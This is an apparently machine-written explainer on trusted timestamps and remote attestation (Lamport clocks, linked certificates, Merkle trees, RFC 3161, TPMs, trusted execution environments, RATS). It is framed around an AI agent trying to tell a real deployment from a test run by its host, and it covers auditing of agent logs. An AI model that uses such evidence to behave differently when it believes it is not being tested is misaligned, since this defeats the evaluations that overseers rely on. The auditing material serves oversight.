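# Trusted time and deployment attestation for autonomous software agents

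## What has to be proved, and to whom

Trusted timestamping provides evidence, from someone other than a record's author, of when the record existed. In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a report of what software the computer has loaded. Cryptographers and hardware engineers developed both techniques for people who have to deal with strangers, such as a patent lawyer reading an inventor's notebook or a customer renting somebody else's server. In the last few years, people have also begun to discuss using them for autonomous agents. An agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line.

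An operator might start such an agent with instructions saying that the date is 4 December 2026 and that its job is to repair a company's live systems. The agent can read the system clock, list files, open web pages and query a database. Every answer it gets passes through its host, meaning whoever controls the machine it runs on, and the host can read or alter the agent's inputs, clock and memory. If the instructions are true, this is a deployment, so the agent's actions affect real people and systems, and a table it deletes is gone. But the instructions may be part of a test that somebody is running on another day against a copy of the company's network. The agent can receive the same text in both cases.

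There are four things the agent might want to know here:

- In what order did events happen? (Did the last backup finish before someone changed the database?)
- How much time has passed? (A colleague asked it to wait 24 hours before deleting the old copy. Has it waited that long?)
- What is the date now?
- Are the software and systems around it what they claim to be? (Is this the company's own database, or a copy?)

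Proof of one of these things (order, duration, date or deployment) is often not proof of the others. A log with numbered entries can establish the order of events without any dates, and a stopwatch can measure an hour without showing when that hour occurred. A test can run on 4 December 2026 with an accurate clock, so a correct date is no evidence of a deployment. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) separates order from date with the example of a laboratory notebook, whose owner needs both a trustworthy date for each entry and proof of the exact sequence.

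### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma in a forty-page contract produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Two files with the same hash (a "collision") must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but for a hash of n bits an attacker who searches by trial needs about 2^(n/2) attempts, or 2^128 for the common length of 256 bits. That figure assumes the function has no flaws, and people can find flaws in a function years after it is introduced. Bayer and his co-authors cited Ronald Rivest's MD4 as reasonably secure, but an ordinary PC can now find collisions for its successor, MD5, in seconds.

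A hash provides some information about when a document existed. Nobody can make up a document to fit a hash chosen beforehand, so, as Bayer and colleagues put it, "a hash value must follow its associated document in time". If an inventor publishes the hash of a design today and reveals the design in five years, readers can recompute the hash and know that the design is at least five years old. Until then, they can learn very little about the design from the hash, unless the document is so short or predictable that they can guess it and test the guess.

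A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer computes it with a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a software firm signs an update and someone then alters one byte, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed, and that the data have not changed since. It does not show when. As Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, warned US federal agencies, a signing time written into the message gives no assurance unless there is a separate reason to trust that time. A signer can type Monday's date on Friday and the signature will verify. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute that published this guidance, has since withdrawn it. The logic of its worked cases, several of which are useful below, does not depend on that.)

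Anyone who checks a signature also has to know whose public key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a certain name for a limited period. For example, a bank's site might send a browser a certificate that ties the site's key to the bank's domain name from 1 October to 30 December 2026. If the browser does not have the authority's key, it needs a second certificate for that key, and so on up a chain until it reaches a key it already holds.

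*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the check for the Internet's standard form of certificate as a procedure with nine inputs, including the current date and time and the "trust anchor", the authority's key from which the chain begins. The procedure establishes neither of these two inputs. It compares the date it receives with the validity period of each certificate in the chain, and it accepts the anchor because the key arrived by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure", for instance along with the browser when the user installed it. The bank's certificate passes if the clock reads 4 December 2026 but fails if it reads 4 February 2027, even though nothing about the bank has changed. A pass therefore shows that the clock and the certificate agree, but not that the clock is right.

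The anchor is a root of trust, meaning a key or component that a proof relies on without establishing that it is trustworthy. Every method of trusted time or attestation has one. It may be a company's signing key, a secret that a manufacturer burned into a chip, or the assumption that most participants in a public network are honest. When assessing a proof, it helps to identify the root first and then ask how the verifier obtained it.

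A Merkle tree lets one published hash stand for many records. Suppose four people submit documents with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. A service hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. The owner of the third document keeps h4 and h12, with a note of which side each goes on. Anyone given these can hash the document to get h3, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine that with h12, and check that the result matches the published root. For N documents, each owner keeps about log2 N hashes, or about 20 for a million documents. Ralph Merkle had devised such trees for a directory of public keys, and Bayer and colleagues adapted them so that many unremarkable records could share one newspaper advertisement.

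All of these checks also succeed on old evidence. A signature that verified last year will verify today, so an attacker can record a message and send it again. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which writers of Internet standards follow when they describe threats, points out that the attacker can do this without being able to read the message. For example, replaying an encrypted order can make a stock trade go through twice.

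The remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable value that the verifier sends and the other side must include in its signed reply. For example, a bank can send a new random number with each payment request and have the customer's card sign the number together with the payment. A signature from an earlier request then fails because it contains the wrong number. Evidence is fresh if it was produced recently and is not a replay. Barker's guidance also allows counters and timestamps as nonces but recommends random values, because an attacker who can predict the value can collect the signed reply in advance. On Barker's analysis, the nonce makes the signature fresh, but the signed message may be years old.

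### Two bounds on time

Evidence about time usually establishes a bound. An earliest-time bound shows that something happened no earlier than a given time. To establish one, the record has to depend on an event that nobody could have predicted. A latest-time bound shows that something existed no later than a given time, which requires the record to affect an event that other people can observe.

Suppose somebody photographs a contract beside the front page of a newspaper of 4 December 2026. Nobody knew those headlines a week before, so the photograph is no older than the newspaper. Kidnappers in films use the same device to show that a hostage is alive, as Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) recalls in an introduction to the subject. The photograph gives no latest-time bound at all, since the photographer might have kept the newspaper for ten years before taking the picture.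 Nor does it give an earliest-time bound for the contract, which could be much older than the picture of it. (It also assumes that nobody edited the picture. The digital equivalent, signing the contract together with a hash of the front page, avoids that problem but dates only the signature.)

The value has to be public as well as unpredictable, because the verifier must be able to find out when it appeared. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list, in the thread *Best Internet crypto clock*, pointed out that a hash of a newspaper website's front page is hard to check afterwards, because the page keeps changing and different readers receive different versions. The contributor suggested hashing the closing prices of a set of New York stocks instead, since these stay on record for years.

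A notary's stamp can show that a document existed by a certain date, but not how long it had existed before then. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the example of a scientist who writes dated entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves none blank, and has a notary stamp it regularly. The stamps support a claim to have had the ideas "on or before a given date". The postmark on a letter that the scientist mails to herself and leaves unopened supports the same claim, with the same limit.

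A newspaper can provide both bounds. Copying a headline into a record gives an earliest-time bound, and printing the record's hash in the paper as an advertisement gives a latest-time bound. Libraries that keep the paper on microfilm make the printed hash very hard to alter later.

Together, the two bounds give the verifier an interval. If a value V became public at time a, the record contains V, and the record's hash appeared in public at time b, then somebody completed the record between a and b. Barker describes a version that uses a time service both parties trust. The signer obtains a signed timestamp, say for 09:00, signs the message together with that timestamp, and sends the signature back for a second timestamp, say for 09:05. Anyone who trusts the service then knows that the message was signed between 09:00 and 09:05. A shorter gap between the two requests gives a more precise signing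 time, so the guidance advises making the second request as soon as possible.

The interval applies to the act of signing, but people tend to read it as the age of the content. Haber and Stornetta wrote that if any time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, a method can show at most that the document is not younger than claimed. A timestamp is therefore evidence only against back-dating. They allowed one exception, where the stamping is part of making the record. Their example is a telephone switch that cannot put through the next call without data from the previous one, so the time of every call is bounded on both sides.

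The bounds so far have concerned past events, but the agent's question about the date concerns the present, for which a lower bound is easier to prove than an upper one. One genuine headline from 4 December 2026 is enough to show that today is no earlier than that. No stored record can show that today is no later, however many signatures it carries, because it could have been kept and presented later. To rule out a later date, the agent would need a fresh answer to a nonce from someone with a good clock, plus some measure of how long the answer took to arrive.

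### Who does the checking

Whether such evidence is convincing depends on who checks it and on whose machine they check it. In Haber and Stornetta's setting, the suspect is the document's author, who would gain from an earlier date and may be colluding with the timestamping service. The verifier is a sceptical outsider who does the calculations later and independently.

For Internet protocols in general, Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or forge any message, but that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. They call protecting someone whose own computer is compromised "extraordinarily difficult" and mostly leave that case out of scope. Certificates and nonces still work within this threat model, but Arkko, in a later draft for the same standards community, argued that a model confined to communications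 is becoming outdated.

This model makes assumptions about the verifier's computer that are easy to overlook. The computer must hold authentic copies of the root keys, generate nonces that nobody else can guess, keep its own clock, and display the actual result of each signature check.

The agent of 4 December is in the opposite position. On an ordinary server, its host can substitute the root keys, choose the supposedly random nonce, set the clock, and overwrite the result of a check after the agent has run it. The party who might be deceiving the agent therefore controls the endpoint, the one place treated as safe in the Internet threat model. The host is usually the agent's own operator or a cloud company with no interest in the matter, and testers have ordinary reasons for building a realistic copy of a company's network. But even an honest host has as much control over what the agent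 sees as a deceptive one would.

The same evidence can be good for one audience and poor for another. Suppose the agent's operator has a timestamping service stamp the hash of the session log on the evening of 4 December 2026. An auditor who receives the log in 2027 can verify the stamp on her own laptop, with keys she obtained herself. If she trusts the service, she can conclude that the log existed by that evening. The agent, looking at the stamp minutes after the service issued it, has only the bytes its host passed on and a verification program that runs on the host's machine.

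## 1978 to 2001: timestamps issued by a service

### Order without a clock

Computers on a network can agree on the order of many events without sharing a clock. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how, starting from a definition of "happened before" that does not mention time. Event a happened before event b if one machine did a and then b, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a series of such steps leads from a to b. In each case, a could have influenced b. Lamport called two events concurrent when neither could have influenced the other, even if one happened an hour earlier by a wall clock.

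To turn this order into numbers, each machine keeps a counter and follows two rules:

- Increase the counter between any two successive events.
- Attach the counter's value to every message sent. On receiving a message, move the counter forward, if necessary, until it exceeds the attached value.

Suppose a backup server's counter reads 7 when a backup finishes and 8 when the server sends a notice to the database server. The database server's counter is at 3, so it jumps to 9 when the notice arrives, and a change made to the database after that gets 10. The backup has a lower number than the change, which satisfies Lamport's "Clock Condition" that if a happened before b, then a has the lower number. However, a lower number does not imply that a happened before b. If the server had never sent the notice, the backup and the change would be concurrent, and their numbers would be no evidence about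 which came first.

Sometimes a system needs a single sequence of events, such as when deciding which of two machines may use a printer. It can sort events by number and break ties with any fixed ranking of the machines, but part of the resulting order is arbitrary and may contradict the order users know to be true. In Lamport's example, a person issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request there. The second request can get the lower number because the phone call did not pass through the network. The friends could avoid this by sharing the first request's number over the phone.

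The other remedy is to use physical clocks and keep them close together. Lamport proved that machines can keep their clocks within about d(2κτ + ξ) of each other by exchanging messages, where d is the largest number of hops between two machines, κ is the error in the clocks' rate, τ is the longest gap between messages on a link, and ξ is the uncertainty in a message's delay. With three hops, an error of one part in a million, a message every 1,000 seconds and 10 milliseconds of uncertainty, the clocks stay within about 36 milliseconds of each other, which is less time than any phone call takes.

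This works only if every machine follows the rules. A counter value is just a number, so a machine whose owner would gain from an earlier place in the sequence can send a lower one.

### Linked certificates

Haber and Stornetta wanted timestamps that would resist this kind of cheating. They began with a deliberately naive design, a "digital safety-deposit box", in which the client sends a document to a service that records the date and keeps a copy. The service can read every document, has to store them all, may garble or lose some, and can lie about the date.

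Hashes and signatures solve every problem with a timestamping service except that the service can lie about the date. The client sends only the hash of the document. The service adds the date and time, signs the result, sends it back and stores nothing, and the client immediately checks that the hash and the time are right. But the service can also sign a false date. If a client bribes it in June to certify a document as of 3 March, the signature will verify. Haber and Stornetta observe more generally that if running a procedure on a document and a time produces a certificate, a forger can later run the same procedure with that earlier time.

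Their solution was to make each certificate depend on other people's requests. The service cannot know these in advance, and cannot take them back once it has answered them. For the nth request, the service signs the certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

which contains the sequence number, the time, the client's identification number, the hash the client submitted, and linking information from the previous request:

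Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Each Lₙ includes a hash of Lₙ₋₁, so every certificate depends on the whole sequence before it. After processing the next request, the service also tells the client the identity of the next requester.

Suppose Ana made request 500 on 3 March and Ben made request 501. In June, Ana wants the service to replace her document with another. But since March, Ben has had a certificate that contains the hash of Ana's original document, and the new document would match that certificate only if it had the same hash. Anyone who doubts Ana's timestamp can therefore ask Ben for his certificate, then ask the client who made request 502, and continue in either direction for as long as they like.

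Post-dating fails because a certificate must contain the requests that arrive just before it, and in March the service cannot yet have the requests that will arrive in June. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, adds that the future requests must be unpredictable enough and outside the service's control. A service with three customers, two of them its own employees, would not meet this condition.

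The service and its accomplices can still collude to make up a whole chain of certificates, with Ana's in the middle and each accomplice vouching for the next. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged this but said the chain would have to be "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". The scheme's security therefore depends partly on how much of the chain a challenger is willing to check. It also depends on honest clients keeping their certificates for years. To reduce that dependence, Haber and Stornetta proposed a variant that links each certificate to the k before it, so that a challenger needs to find only one of the next k clients.

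They also proposed a scheme without a central service. The client feeds the document's hash y into a public pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short input into a long, random-looking output, and reads the output as a list of k other clients. Each of them signs y together with the current time, and the k signatures make up the timestamp. Because the hash determines the signers, the client cannot choose friendly ones.

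If a fraction ε of all clients would lie, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes before finding one whose k witnesses are all liars. With 10% liars and 20 witnesses, that is 10^20 attempts. Haber and Stornetta thought that the scheme would work even with 90% liars, though the same protection would then take about 440 witnesses, all of whom would have to sign promptly. They suggested accepting a timestamp when only some of the witnesses reply, but this requires a still larger k. The scheme also needs a directory of clients that prevents anyone from registering under thousands of false names, which would raise ε.

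### Trees and newspapers

To check a doubtful certificate in a linked chain, a challenger may have to go through every certificate between it and one they trust. Bayer and colleagues therefore replaced the chain with a Merkle tree and published only its root.

Suppose a service receives a million documents in one round. Hashing them in pairs leaves 500,000 hashes, hashing those in pairs leaves 250,000, and the 20th pairing leaves a single root. (When a row has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired.) Number the documents from zero and follow number 700,000. Some of the 20 steps on its owner's path to the root are:

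| Pairing | Position of her hash in the row | Position of the hash she keeps | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 700,001 | right |
| 2 | 350,000 | 350,001 | right |
| 6 | 21,875 | 21,874 | left |
| 7 | 10,937 | 10,936 | left |
| 19 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | left |

With hashes of 32 bytes, the whole path takes up 640 bytes. A verifier needs nothing from the other 999,999 clients.

The company Surety has run a similar service since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts. At each interval it builds a tree of the new requests and hashes the root with the previous interval's value, so the latest value depends on every request since the service began. Once a week it prints a value in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Our Technology* explains that anyone can check a timestamp from the printed value and the customer's own record, without the company's help.

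Printing the value in a newspaper deals with the fake chain, because a challenger can check whether a chain leads to the printed value instead of telephoning one client after another. Surety claims that nobody, including Surety itself, can backdate a timestamp. That seems right for dates before the last printed value, provided the hash function remains secure. But the newspaper alone can't verify what the company does between advertisements. If a document is stamped on Tuesday and covered by the value in Sunday's paper, the paper shows only that it existed by Sunday. To confirm the Tuesday date, a sceptic has to rely on Surety's own records or on values that other customers happened to keep.

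According to Decentralized Thoughts, the design also assumes that the service does not turn requests away, and that the newspaper lasts and shows every reader the same content. The last condition is easy to meet with a printed newspaper sold in several countries. It is much harder to meet for an agent that gets its newspaper through its host, because the agent cannot compare its copy with anyone else's.

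Bayer and colleagues noted that a tree doesn't guarantee a minimum number of witnesses or ensure that they keep their records, and that a plain chain is the most direct way to prove an exact sequence. They imagined a combined system in which a company would chain its own accounting entries and send a summary to a shared service. The service would build trees from many such summaries and have randomly chosen participants witness each root.

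### Relative order instead of dates

In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998), Buldas, Laud and colleagues objected that clients of the simple signing service have to trust it unconditionally. Nobody can verify afterwards that the service issued a timestamp at the time written in it, and if the signing key leaks, all the old timestamps become unreliable. They were also wary of the dates in linked certificates. The links fix the order of the certificates, but the service still fills in the time tₙ, so a service whose clock runs a day slow can still produce a consistent chain.

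They concluded that the best achievable result is "relative temporal authentication", in which a verifier can establish which of two documents the service stamped first, though not which was written first. To establish a date, the verifier also needs reference points. Suppose an auditor has the service stamp a random number at noon on 3 December, by her own watch, and another at noon on 5 December. If the timestamp on a company's log falls between these two in the chain, she knows the service stamped the log between those times, without having to trust any date the service wrote. This works only if she starts before the log is stamped. Someone who arrives a year later has to rely on reference points from somebody else, such as a newspaper.

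A tree can show that two documents belong to the same round, but a verifier has to rely on the service to report which came first. Buldas and colleagues therefore went back to a chain and added shortcuts. In their scheme, each timestamp contains a hash of the previous one and of another from further back. Timestamp 10, for instance, links to 9 and 7. To show that timestamp 4 came before timestamp 10, a verifier can go from 10 to 7, 6, 5 and 4, which takes four links instead of six. The saving grows quickly with longer chains. They proved that for timestamps numbered below 2^k, the shortest path has at most 3k − 5 links, which is 55 for a chain of a million.

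They also wanted a court to be able to tell who had cheated. A client should check each timestamp as soon as it arrives, while the service's signature is still good evidence. If two correctly signed timestamps later contradict each other, the service is to blame. A service falsely accused of issuing a timestamp can produce all the timestamps from that round, show that they lead to the published value, and point out that the disputed one is missing.

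### The Internet standard of 2001

The Internet's standard nevertheless uses the simple signing service. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, usually known as RFC 3161, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) describe how a client asks a time-stamping authority to sign a hash together with the time. They require the authority to use a trustworthy source of time but do not define "trustworthy". Each authority publishes its policy, and clients decide whether to accept it.

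The client's request contains the hash of the data, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a nonce and the policy the client wants. It does not identify the client, and the authority may not examine the hash beyond checking that it has the right length. The authority replies with a status code and, if all is well, a signed token. For the session log of 4 December 2026, the main fields of the token might look like this:

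| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the authority's standard policy | rules under which the authority issued the token |
| Message imprint | SHA-256, and the hash of the log | what the authority stamped |
| Serial number | 48213 | unique among this authority's tokens |
| Generation time | 20261204183000Z | 18:30:00 UTC on 4 December 2026 |
| Accuracy | 1 second | possible error in either direction |
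| Ordering | false | see below |
| Nonce | the number from the request | ties the reply to this request |

When the token arrives, the client checks that the status code shows no error, that the imprint matches the one it sent, that the token identifies the authority's correct certificate, and that the signature verifies. It then checks that the reply is fresh by comparing the generation time with a trusted local clock or, if it has none, by looking for its nonce. It should then check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked (withdrawn before its expiry date) and whether the policy suits the client's purpose.

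A client that has a nonce but no clock can use the token to learn roughly what time it is. Adams and colleagues warn that an attacker on the network can delay the reply, so such a client should be suspicious of any answer that takes too long, which requires some way to measure the wait. If a client receives a token for 18:30:00 after what it believes is two seconds, but the wait was really an hour, its time will be an hour off. Later protocols such as Roughtime, in which servers sign the current time in response to a nonce, have the same limitation.

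The example token shows that the authority created it between 18:29:59 and 18:30:01, so the log existed by 18:30:01. Suppose the same authority issues a second token, for a record of a database change, with a generation time of 18:30:01.5 and the same accuracy. Under the standard, two tokens can be put in order only if the gap between their generation times is greater than the sum of their accuracies. Here the gap is 1.5 seconds and the sum is 2, so the intervals overlap and the authority may or may not have stamped the log first. A third token with the same accuracy and a generation time of 18:30:03 is 3 seconds after the first, so it definitely came later. It is only 1.5 seconds after the second, so those two cannot be put in order.

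If an authority sets the ordering flag to true, anyone can sort its tokens by generation time alone, however close together they are. The serial numbers cannot be used for this, since the standard requires them to be unique but not to increase. Clients have to trust the authority about the order, because the token contains no links they could use to check it. The flag also does not cover tokens from other authorities. To tell which came first, the log's token or one from another authority that is accurate to half a second, a verifier needs their times to differ by more than 1.5 seconds.

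### When the key leaks or grows old

The worst failure is the one that Buldas and colleagues had pointed to. If a thief copies the authority's key in March 2027, he can produce a token for 4 December 2026 that looks exactly like a real one. The genuine token for the session log then loses its value too, because nobody can tell it apart from a forgery. The instruction in RFC 3161 is to stop trusting every token signed with that key. Two precautions can save some of them. The authority can keep a record of all the tokens it issued, which may help to separate the genuine ones from the backdated ones, and clients can get a second token from another authority, so that a thief needs two keys. (Haber and Stornetta had remarked that their links constrain time even without signatures. A chain whose values are already in a newspaper does not collapse when a key leaks.)

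An authority may also retire a key that has not been stolen. It then revokes the key's certificate and gives a reason, such as having replaced the key, and tokens issued before the revocation remain valid. If it omits the reason, verifiers must reject all tokens signed with that key, including those issued before the revocation. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend that authorities always give a reason.

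Keys and hash functions also become less secure over time, so a token that has to last for decades needs renewal. The owner has it stamped again, with a newer key or a stronger hash function, while the old method is still secure. The new timestamp shows that the old token existed when only the authority could have made it, so the old date can still be trusted.

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing a timestamp by stamping only the old certificate again. That certificate contains only the document's old hash, so if someone later finds a way to make another document with the same hash, the renewed certificate will fit both documents equally well. Working with Bayer, they later corrected the mistake by requiring the new timestamp to cover the document and the certificate together. Stamping both with the new hash function ties the renewal to the document's actual text.

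### Present use

One of the main uses of such tokens is to let verifiers accept other signatures after the signer's certificate has expired or been revoked. Suppose a developer signs a program on 3 March, gets a token for the signature five minutes later, and discovers on 10 March that someone has stolen her signing key. She has her certificate revoked as of that day. A user who installs the program in May checks that the time in the token falls within the certificate's validity period and before the revocation, then accepts the signature. If the token were from 11 March, the user would have to reject the signature. Adams and colleagues describe this procedure in an appendix and note that a policy may allow a key's owner some time to report a theft, in which case a verifier cannot be certain of a signature until that time has passed.

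Software publishers depend more on timestamps as the lifetimes of their certificates get shorter. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and companies such as Microsoft agree on common rules, has limited code-signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 to 460 days, but people go on installing programs for much longer than that. A timestamp certificate may last up to 135 months, so a stolen timestamping key is very useful to someone who also has a developer's old signing key. They can sign malware today and date it to when the developer's certificate was still valid. Under the Forum's *Ballot CSC 26* (2024), the keys of the certificate authorities that vouch for timestamp signers have had to stay in offline hardware since 15 April 2025. The key that signs the timestamps themselves has to be available whenever a request comes in, so it cannot have quite the same protection.

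Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, uses much shorter-lived certificates. A developer's certificate expires soon after she uses it, so she has no long-lived key to lose. When a user checks the signature months later, the certificate has expired, so the user needs evidence that the developer signed while it was valid. Sigstore's software accepts either a token from a time-stamping authority or the time at which Rekor, the project's public log of signatures, recorded the entry. Rekor is a transparency log, a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect and to which the operator can only append.

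The second version of Rekor, announced as generally available in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, no longer provides that time. As NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains, Rekor v2 entries carry no signed timestamp, so signers must get one from a separate RFC 3161 authority. NVIDIA's signing tool stops if no authority is available. This division of work is sensible in that the log proves inclusion and the authority supplies the date, but the date again depends on one signature. Many people depend on it. According to Sigstore, the Python package index PyPI adopted its signed attestations in November 2024, the Java repository Maven Central followed in January 2025, and NVIDIA began to sign AI models in its NGC catalogue in July 2025.

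The same tools suit logs of agents' actions. RFC 3161 lists log entries among the things an authority might stamp, and Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1991 that a company could hash each day's documents into a single log and have only the log stamped. They thought this would work best for records that nobody yet has a reason to falsify. Agents' logs are often such records, because an agent may run thousands of commands in a day and its operator may learn only weeks later that one of them deleted a customer's files. If the operator then edited the entry, the log would no longer match the hash in the token.

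How well this protects the log depends on how often the operator has it stamped. With one token at midnight, an operator who notices the deletion at noon has twelve hours to rewrite the morning's entries. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one and the operator has the latest hash stamped every minute, he has about a minute. He could still keep two logs from the start, have both stamped, and show the auditor whichever looks better, since the authority does not record who requested a timestamp or check what the hash stands for. A public log makes that harder, provided the auditor knows where to look for the operator's entries.

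A timestamp token does not prove that a log entry is true. The host can write that the agent asked for permission when it did not, and get a valid token for that entry a second later. An auditor also cannot tell from the token whether an agent wrote the log, or which version of the agent did. To determine that, the auditor needs evidence about the software that was running on the machine.

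## 2003 to 2026: machines that report which software they run

An auditor can ask a machine which program wrote a log, but an intruder who has replaced that program can make the replacement give the original's name and version. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The usual remedy is a separate component that the machine's software cannot alter. It receives a hash of each program before the program starts and later signs a summary of those hashes.

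On most PCs and servers this component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a small chip on the main board or a protected part of another chip. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of hardware and software companies, writes the specification. The structures in use today go back to version 1.2, which the consortium set out in *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2003). Version 2.0 replaced the hash function SHA-1, for which people can now find collisions, with stronger ones such as SHA-256.

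### Registers that software can only extend

A TPM contains a set of Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register by sending a measurement m, which is the hash of some piece of software, and the TPM then calculates

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end.

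Suppose a register holds only zeros when a server is switched on. The firmware hashes the boot loader to get m₁, extends the register and starts the loader. The loader does the same with the operating system's kernel (m₂), and the kernel with the database program (m₃). The register passes through these values:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

The final value depends on all three programs and on the order in which they started. (A real server spreads the measurements over several registers, so that an update to the kernel does not change the value for the firmware.)

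An attacker who has replaced the boot loader gets control too late to hide the change, because the firmware measured the replacement before starting it. The malicious loader can extend the register repeatedly, but to restore an expected value it would have to find a measurement that produces a hash chosen in advance, which nobody can feasibly do. Restarting the server resets the register, but the firmware then measures the loader again.

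No earlier program measures the code that takes the first measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues call this code the Root of Trust for Measurement and warn that if its measurement is unreliable, the whole chain of measurements is in doubt. Manufacturers therefore try to make the code unchangeable or let it accept only signed updates. Later measurements can also be unreliable, because a TPM records whatever the software sends without inspecting the machine itself. An approved kernel with a bug in its measuring code can therefore leave a harmful program out of the record.

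### Quotes and reference values

A verifier on another machine learns the register values by requesting a quote, which works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of the registers it wants.
2. The TPM hashes the values of those registers and signs the result together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine sends the quote and a log of everything it measured.
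4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and whether the reply came within its time limit. It then extends an imaginary register with each entry in the log and compares the results with the quote.
5. Finally, it compares the entries with reference values, which are the hashes of software it is willing to accept.

The machine's own software writes the log and could leave out an entry, but then the verifier's calculation would not match the signed values.

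The attestation key is also restricted to signing data that the TPM has put together. Otherwise, the operating system could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. *TPM2 Quote* lists the signed fields in this order: a marker showing that the TPM produced the data, the name of the key, the nonce, the TPM's clock and restart counters, the firmware version, and the selected registers with a hash of their values. The clock counts milliseconds while the chip has power, so it doesn't give the date. But if the reset counter has gone up between two quotes, the verifier knows that the machine restarted.

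The software's publisher usually supplies the reference values as a signed list. Firmware, boot loaders and kernels start once and in a fixed order, so the publisher can fairly easily work out the correct register value beforehand. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order. Two healthy servers may then have different values in the same register, so the verifier has to go through the log, which can contain thousands of entries.

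The verifier's owner also has to decide what counts as acceptable. Fedorkow and colleagues note that if someone starts a machine from a removable drive, one administrator would treat it as a break-in and another as an authorised repair.

Even a perfect match shows only that the machine loaded the software on the list. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash means little to customers until somebody connects it to something real, such as an audit. A vendor could pay for one audit that all its customers rely on, or publish its programs and record their hashes in a transparency log. The log doesn't guarantee that anybody has read the code, but it stops a cloud company from installing a malicious version and hiding the fact afterwards.

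### Keeping the host out

A TPM has two drawbacks for someone who rents a server. The customer has to approve everything that the server loads, including the cloud company's firmware and system software. And an approved operating system still lets its administrator read the memory of the customer's program.

Trusted execution environments deal with both problems by isolating part of the machine from the rest. Intel's SGX, which appeared in its processors in 2015, isolates part of one application, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others. The processor encrypts the isolated memory and prevents the host's operating system and hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines) from accessing it. The customer then has to approve only the processor, its firmware and the software inside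 the isolated part.

For machine learning, the isolation also has to cover the accelerator chips that do most of the computing. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated virtual machine.

Software inside the environment can ask for a signed report, which plays the same part as a TPM's quote. The three systems use different formats but report much the same things:

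| Content of the report | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the initial code and data | 32 bytes | 48 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Measurements added while running | none | four registers that software can extend | none |
| Data chosen by the software inside | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Settings, such as whether debugging is on | yes | yes | yes |
| Security version of the processor's firmware | yes | yes | yes |

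The verifier needs to check the settings as well as the hash. The host can read the memory of an SGX enclave in debugging mode, yet that enclave can have the same hash as one in normal use.

The 64 bytes of chosen data can hold the verifier's nonce, but developers often use them for a hash of the nonce and a public key. The program creates the key pair inside the environment and keeps the private key there. A customer who checks the report can then encrypt her data with the public key, knowing that only the program identified in the report can decrypt it.

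The signature is the last link in a chain of certificates that starts with the manufacturer. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key belonging to one chip. AMD derives the chip's key from a secret in the chip and the version of its firmware, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot sign as if it had the update. Intel's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for each processor. The processor's key certifies the attestation key of a special Intel enclave, which signs the reports of other enclaves.

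In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), the verifier checks only that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh. The root of trust is the manufacturer, including the factory where it puts secrets into its chips.

### Roles and freshness in the RATS architecture

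By this time each vendor had its own words for the same steps. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary as RFC 9334. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define roles that different organisations can fill. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented server:

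- The server is the Attester. It produces Evidence, such as a quote or a report.
- The processor's manufacturer is the Endorser, since its certificates support the signature on the Evidence.
- The software's publisher is the Reference Value Provider.
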